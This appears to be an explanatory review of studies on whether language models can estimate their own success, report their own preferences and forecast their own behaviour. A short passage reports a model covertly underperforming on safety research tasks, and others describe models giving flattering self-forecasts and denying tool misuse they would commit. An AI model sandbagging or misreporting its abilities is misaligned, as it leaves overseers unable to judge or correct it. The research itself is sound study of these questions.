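A language model's calibration is easier to measure than a person's because the model can attempt a thousand tasks in an afternoon. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving a task, and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the problem before making its estimate.

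Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance between tasks they could and could not solve. More capable models were generally no better at calibration or discrimination, except in the Claude family, where both improved from weaker to stronger models.

In a second experiment, the models received nine contracts in a row. A model could decline each contract, or accept it and earn a dollar if its program worked or lose a dollar if it did not. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

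Agent C in the earlier table misses out on profit because it is overconfident. At these prices, a contract is worth taking if the chance of success is above 50 percent. C rates every task at 70 or 90 percent, so it accepts all ten and breaks even. If it took only the tasks it rated at 90, it would pass four and fail one, for a profit of three dollars. Its ratings separate good contracts from bad ones well enough to make money, but they are too high for it to turn the bad ones down.

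Some models learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, though its discrimination did not improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned almost nothing. All the models remained overconfident, even when given a record of their failures.

Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions were consistent with its stated estimates and some dislike of risk. The estimates were therefore closely tied to what the models did, unlike many of the explanations people give. But the contracts were unusually easy to tell apart. The researchers mostly chose tasks that either all or none of the original models had solved, so a model could do well by recognising which tasks were hard for models in general.

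The third experiment used longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though working on a problem should reveal how hard it is. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination between successes and failures was significantly better after the task than after the first action for only four of the ten models.

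The Sonnet models' estimates improved at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which helped separate these from the tasks they would fail. Then it slowly rose on the failed tasks too, and the difference shrank. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the rest.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

A second study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the project's files but not run them. During the attempt, it saw the first quarter, half or three quarters of the work. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished program.

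| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Estimates made afterwards were 34 to 55 points too high. For all three models, they were also slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures than estimates made before the work began, though with only 100 tasks, each model's difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking program distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. On one task where the program failed, the copy that had seen only the problem estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because success depended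 on an exact setting that it could not look up. The copy that saw the finished program estimated 82 percent, because the logic seemed sound.

Claude's confidence fell during its attempts by about as much when they succeeded (46 points on average) as when they failed (38 points). By the three-quarter mark, Claude was underconfident by ten points, and stopping its attempts whenever its confidence collapsed would have ended some that were going to succeed.

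The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results may also differ because of who was judging. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion, which an unfinished attempt usually contains.

They also asked the reviewer to find bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount whether the program worked or not, so the search for bugs made it less confident but no better at telling working programs from failing ones. A standard statistical correction to GPT's original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell 16 points for programs that failed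 and 8 points for those that worked, which raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although this improvement could be due to chance.

Developers have released stronger models since both studies, so the figures may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### Confidence a model computes and confidence it states

A model can contain information about whether it will succeed that is missing from the number it states. People on the verge of remembering a word often know that they know it. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen and Llama models for a similar state, using 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese. A model had to name the word that fitted each definition, and it counted as failing if it did not produce the word in any of 21 attempts.

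Given a definition of "unilateralism", one model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It could still pick the right word from four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when researchers told it that the first letter was "u". But when they rejected its wrong answer and asked whether the word was on the tip of its tongue or it did not know the word, it reported not knowing. Across the models, tip-of-the-tongue reports were about equally likely whether or not the model could recognise the missing word.

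Xia and colleagues also asked the models, before they tried to name a word, how confident they were from 0 to 100 that they could pick it out of four options. These ratings were no better than chance at separating the words a model would name from those it would not. The researchers then asked a yes-or-no version of the question and measured the probability the model gave to the word "Yes". This measure did better than chance, as did three others: how much the model's sampled answers varied, the probability it gave to its own answer being correct, and a statistical reading of its internal activity. The four measures scored from 0.52 to 0.84 on the same scale as AUROC.

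The stated ratings were at a disadvantage because the question was about recognising a word, but the researchers scored the answers by whether the model could name it. A model can be rightly confident that it will recognise a word it cannot name. This mismatch does not explain why the probability of "Yes" did better, since that probability came from the same question.

Useful signals inside a model do not show that it has privileged access to its own abilities. The other five models' failures on a word were a better predictor of whether a model would fail on it than a reading of that model's internal activity was. The internal signal may therefore mainly reflect how hard a word is, which an outsider could learn by testing other models.

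Models may also use such signals without stating them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* avoids self-reports and, as in studies of animals, tests whether models act on their own confidence. It found increasingly strong evidence that models released since early 2024 can do this to some extent.

### When an agent does not try

All these studies treat a failed task as one that the agent could not do. But a student who does not want to join the choir can sing badly on purpose at the audition. If she predicted that she would fail, her forecast was correct, yet both the forecast and the performance understate her competence.

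In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items on programming tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as research on making models more capable. Someone who had seen only the first result would have taken it for the limit of the model's ability.

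## What language models say about their own choices and behaviour

Berry and Broadbent's participants practised a task without being shown the rule behind it, then answered questions about the rule. An experimenter can run much the same test on a language model and choose exactly what it learns. The experimenter can also ask for the model's report in a fresh conversation, where it has no record of its choices to consult.

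### Hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth was always buying a condo, for example, and Thor a refrigerator. The two options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random hidden weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and preferred the option with the higher score:

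score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light, −60 for ceiling height and zero for everything else. A condo with 0.5 for light and 0.2 for height scores 80 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.2 = 28. A condo with 0.9 for each scores only 18, so Macbeth turns down the brighter condo because its ceilings are too high.

The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The models then chose between new pairs of options, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the models' own weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

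| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and weights used | .84 | .87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | .54 | .50 |
| Weights used and an untrained copy's report | .10 | −.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after training in self-report | .74 | .75 |

Practice at choosing therefore produced fairly accurate reports, unlike practice in the sugar factory task. The reports could not have come from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The untrained copies served the same role as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, and their guesses were almost useless.

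The rule in this task is also more salient than the one in the sugar factory task, because all five attributes are in view and each has its own effect on the choice. People can do well at such tasks too. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about .80.

To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and then tested them on the other half. This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. An outsider might also have done well here by using common sense, but the experiment only compared each model with itself before and after training.

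Plunkett and colleagues show that a model can learn a usable description of a skill just by practising it. They do not claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may have given the models a tendency to state the matching weights. An outsider with the same 5,000 choices could have calculated the weights, so the results do not demonstrate privileged access.

### Reports that became accurate late in training

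Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings researchers can examine. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the choices alone and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. "Decision performance" is the correlation between the hidden weights and the weights the model used. "Faithfulness" is the correlation between the weights it used and the weights it reported.

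| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model chose well but could not describe how it chose, like the managers of the sugar factory. By the second, its choices were slightly better and its reports were accurate, although nobody had trained it to report. Stanley's human learners also improved at a task some time before they could explain it.

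The model's reports matched its choices moderately well before any training, probably because it used common sense for both. Training then gave it new preferences, and for a while its reports did not reflect them.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the one studied here has 64. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them in layers early enough for the parts that produce language to use them. When they removed the changes made by training, a few layers at a time, the later checkpoint responded five or six layers earlier than the first. The preferences seem to have moved towards the start of the network.

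The researchers tested the idea more directly with a smaller, 40-layer model. When training could change all the layers, the model learned to choose well but not to report accurately. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate. Training only the later layers never produced accurate reports. This is the best evidence that location matters, because the researchers controlled where the model could store its preferences.

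They then examined whether models that report their choices accurately use the same internal representations to choose and to report. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on for the early checkpoint and a matching one for the late checkpoint. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only those built on the late checkpoint reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

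The researchers also switched on only the parts of the add-on that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the view that these models' choices and reports had a common cause.

An inspector could in principle use such a measure on a report she could not check, but it separates groups of models better than individual ones. If the similarity scores in each group are normally distributed, an accurate reporter will score higher than an inaccurate one in only about 82 percent of pairs. The accurate reporters were also all built on a checkpoint that had trained for longer, which might affect similarity in other ways. Within the early checkpoint, similarity was only weakly related to how accurately the model reported on each of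 100 characters (r = .20).

The late improvement in reports also depends on the model. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and it is unclear why. In Google's Gemma 4 family, only the larger of two models ever both chose well and reported accurately, and it did so without delay. The delay also largely disappeared when the largest Qwen3 model could reason in writing before it answered.

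### Forecasting behaviour across situations

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' forecasts of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The forecasts covered behaviour that developers are likely to want to know about, such as giving in to pressure, lying or breaking a rule. The study tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

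One evaluation of sycophancy measured how often a model gave in when it had answered a question correctly and a user insisted on a different answer. Blandfort and Pawar scored forecasts by how well they correlated with the measured rates across academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in. This forecast was the same for every subject, so it scored zero.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
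|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
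| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

When the models had only a description, they forecast worse when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general (+0.04 against +0.16). When they had the exact items, they did no better on the questions about themselves (+0.24 against +0.28). A model that knew its own tendencies should forecast better when asked about itself.

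The control with the record tests whether a model can make special use of its own history. Claude Sonnet 4 read each model's record and made better forecasts than the model itself did, so the useful information was in the record and available to any reader.

The average of other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). Part of this advantage may come from averaging, since the average of several noisy forecasts is usually better than a single one. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and then with each other model's behaviour. Those correlations were +0.27 and +0.25, so a model's answers predicted its own behaviour only slightly better than they predicted other models' behaviour.

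The best forecast in the table did not involve asking anyone. Models behave alike in many situations, which limits how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²,

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the specific share is about 56 percent.

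The share was only about 4 percent for a test of knowledge, because the same subjects were hard for all the models. It was about 97 percent for a task in which the model acts as an airline's agent and customers press it to break company policy. Self-reports in that task could therefore have captured much that was specific to each model, yet they correlated with behaviour at only +0.01 when the models were given a description and +0.11 when they were shown the items. Both correlations are rough because the task had only seven conditions.

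The models' answers may not be entirely generic. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, a model's answers based on the exact items still correlated slightly with its own behaviour (+0.12). But this could also be because the model read the items differently from the other models.

Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. They estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the items. They also gave themselves higher scores on the knowledge test.

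In a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, the models mostly denied that they ever would. These denials did not correlate with how the models behaved, but their answers about AI agents in general did (+0.26).

The three most capable models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, although the data could not rule out a modest advantage. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

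### Questionnaires about a model's character

Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires. If the answers match behaviour poorly, this might only be because human traits such as extraversion do not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 items about language model behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item thirty times, and the answers formed five consistent traits. Three language models and 151 people also rated samples of the models' writing on the same traits. None of the three language models rated models from its own developer.

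| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of AI judges' ratings with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | .18 | .59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses more) | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and disclaimers) | .40 | .53 |
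| Average | .09 | .51 |

The people and the AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings. Guardedness is the most informative example because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

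Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation is .40, or .71 after correcting for measurement noise. But with only 25 models, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12).

A model's answers can be consistent without measuring any stable trait. Contreras also gave the models short scenarios and asked them to choose among four responses. The scenarios covered the same tendencies as the direct statements, but the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07). The self-reports therefore depended heavily on how the question was asked.

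On responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with the AI judges (.53) than with people (.18). This difference was statistically significant, but only in a single test that did not correct for the other comparisons. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked fairly well for this trait.

### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

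Nisbett and Wilson tested for privileged access by checking whether people explain themselves better than outsiders can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test with language models. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, without letting it write the answer first. For example, if the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second character of its response, it should answer "u".

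Without extra training, models did no better, or only slightly better, on such questions than if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on thousands of facts about its own answers, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. They then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Correct when predicting itself | Correct when the other model predicted it |
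|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Capability alone cannot explain this, because GPT-4o was the more capable model and so should have predicted both better. More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

Two further results are hard to explain by training data. The researchers trained the models only on their most likely answers, but the models could also estimate roughly how likely their other answers were. And when the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour (35.4 percent correct) better than its old behaviour (21.7 percent), although it was given no description of the change.

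Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself. It works out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then finds the second letter. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first word. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure from a user, which matters more in practice. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 percent.

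Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the comparison did not control for how similar the two models were. An identical twin may predict her sister better than a stranger can, by imagining what she would do herself. Likewise, if a nearly identical model can predict a model's behaviour as well as the model predicts its own, the model's advantage over a different model comes from similarity and does not require special access.

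Researchers tested 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentences, which show its grammatical preferences, with its answers to questions such as which of two sentences is better English. The answers were usually right, but they correlated only weakly with the model's own probabilities, at most about .25, and matched a near-twin's about as well. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result.

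These models had no training in self-report, so their failure does not contradict what Binder and colleagues found after training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) test the similarity objection more directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, such as one that responds to city names. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for describing its own features. Qwen3 8B, from a different family, scored 70, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored between 64 and 74. But Llama 3 8B, the previous version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.

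A model can therefore describe its own workings better than a more capable but unrelated model can, but perhaps no better than a closely related one. This supports Song's objection to treating every advantage over another model as special self-knowledge. Binder's main finding still holds, because something inside the model helped it predict itself, and a very different model could not learn this from the same examples.

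### Reports about internal states

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, argues that privileged access should be part of the definition of introspection. If somebody takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report that she has a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. The paper therefore counts a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any report an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

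Researchers tested whether four language models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each model wrote a sentence and judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. Their judgements were no more accurate than those other models made about them, and no better than chance.

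This definition may be too strict for Binder's experiment to meet, although Song and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence of privileged access. An outsider can find the second letter of a model's answer by giving the model the prompt and reading the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction and is more reliable.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also require that an introspecting model represent one of its internal states as an internal state. Their reason is that everything a model writes depends on its internal states, including its verdict on whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. By this standard, Binder's models may have had privileged access without introspecting, because they could have succeeded by running the ordinary process that produces an answer. Plunkett's models may have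 been stating stored facts about themselves instead of monitoring their choices as they made them.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that seemed to show models reporting their internal activity. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activity they produced in a model, and the model learned from examples to predict a sentence's group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the model's initial encoding of the words did at least as well, so the model could have succeeded without any information about its later activity.

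Lindsey at Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything, which it sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an alteration in these trials too. They did not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when they could answer "the prompt was manipulated", so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

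A model can also contain information about such an alteration without reporting it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. In two of the models, a simple statistical reading of the same activity detected the alteration with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). A model trained to report alterations did so almost perfectly, so Ferrara attributes the failure to the path from the internal state to the words.

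### Which reports have passed which tests

The table lists the reports by subject. The first results column shows how accurate the reports were, and the second shows whether a model did better than an outsider.

| Subject of the report | Accurate? | Better than an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind its choices, after training on the choices | Moderately to highly, in some models | Better than an untrained copy, but not tested against a model that saw the same choices |
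| A property of its next short answer, after training in self-prediction | About half the time | Yes, against a dissimilar model |
| What its internal features respond to, after training | Mostly | Yes against dissimilar models, no against close relatives |
| Which sentence or word it finds more probable | Weakly | No, after allowing for similarity |
| Whether someone has altered its internal activity | At chance in smaller open models; some larger ones notice but confuse alterations with odd prompts | No, a statistical reading of the same activity does better |
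| How often it will behave in a certain way | Weakly | No |
| Its general character | Hardly, except perhaps for verbosity | Not tested |

The clearest successes came after researchers had trained a model on its choices or on correct reports, and they concerned things present in the model's computation when it answers, such as the word it is about to write. Blandfort and Pawar propose that models forecast their general behaviour so badly because it is not present in this way. How often a model gives in to pressure, for example, is measured across thousands of separate conversations, and that rate need not be present in any single computation. Training can teach the model the rate, but what it learned may be out of date as soon as its behaviour changes.
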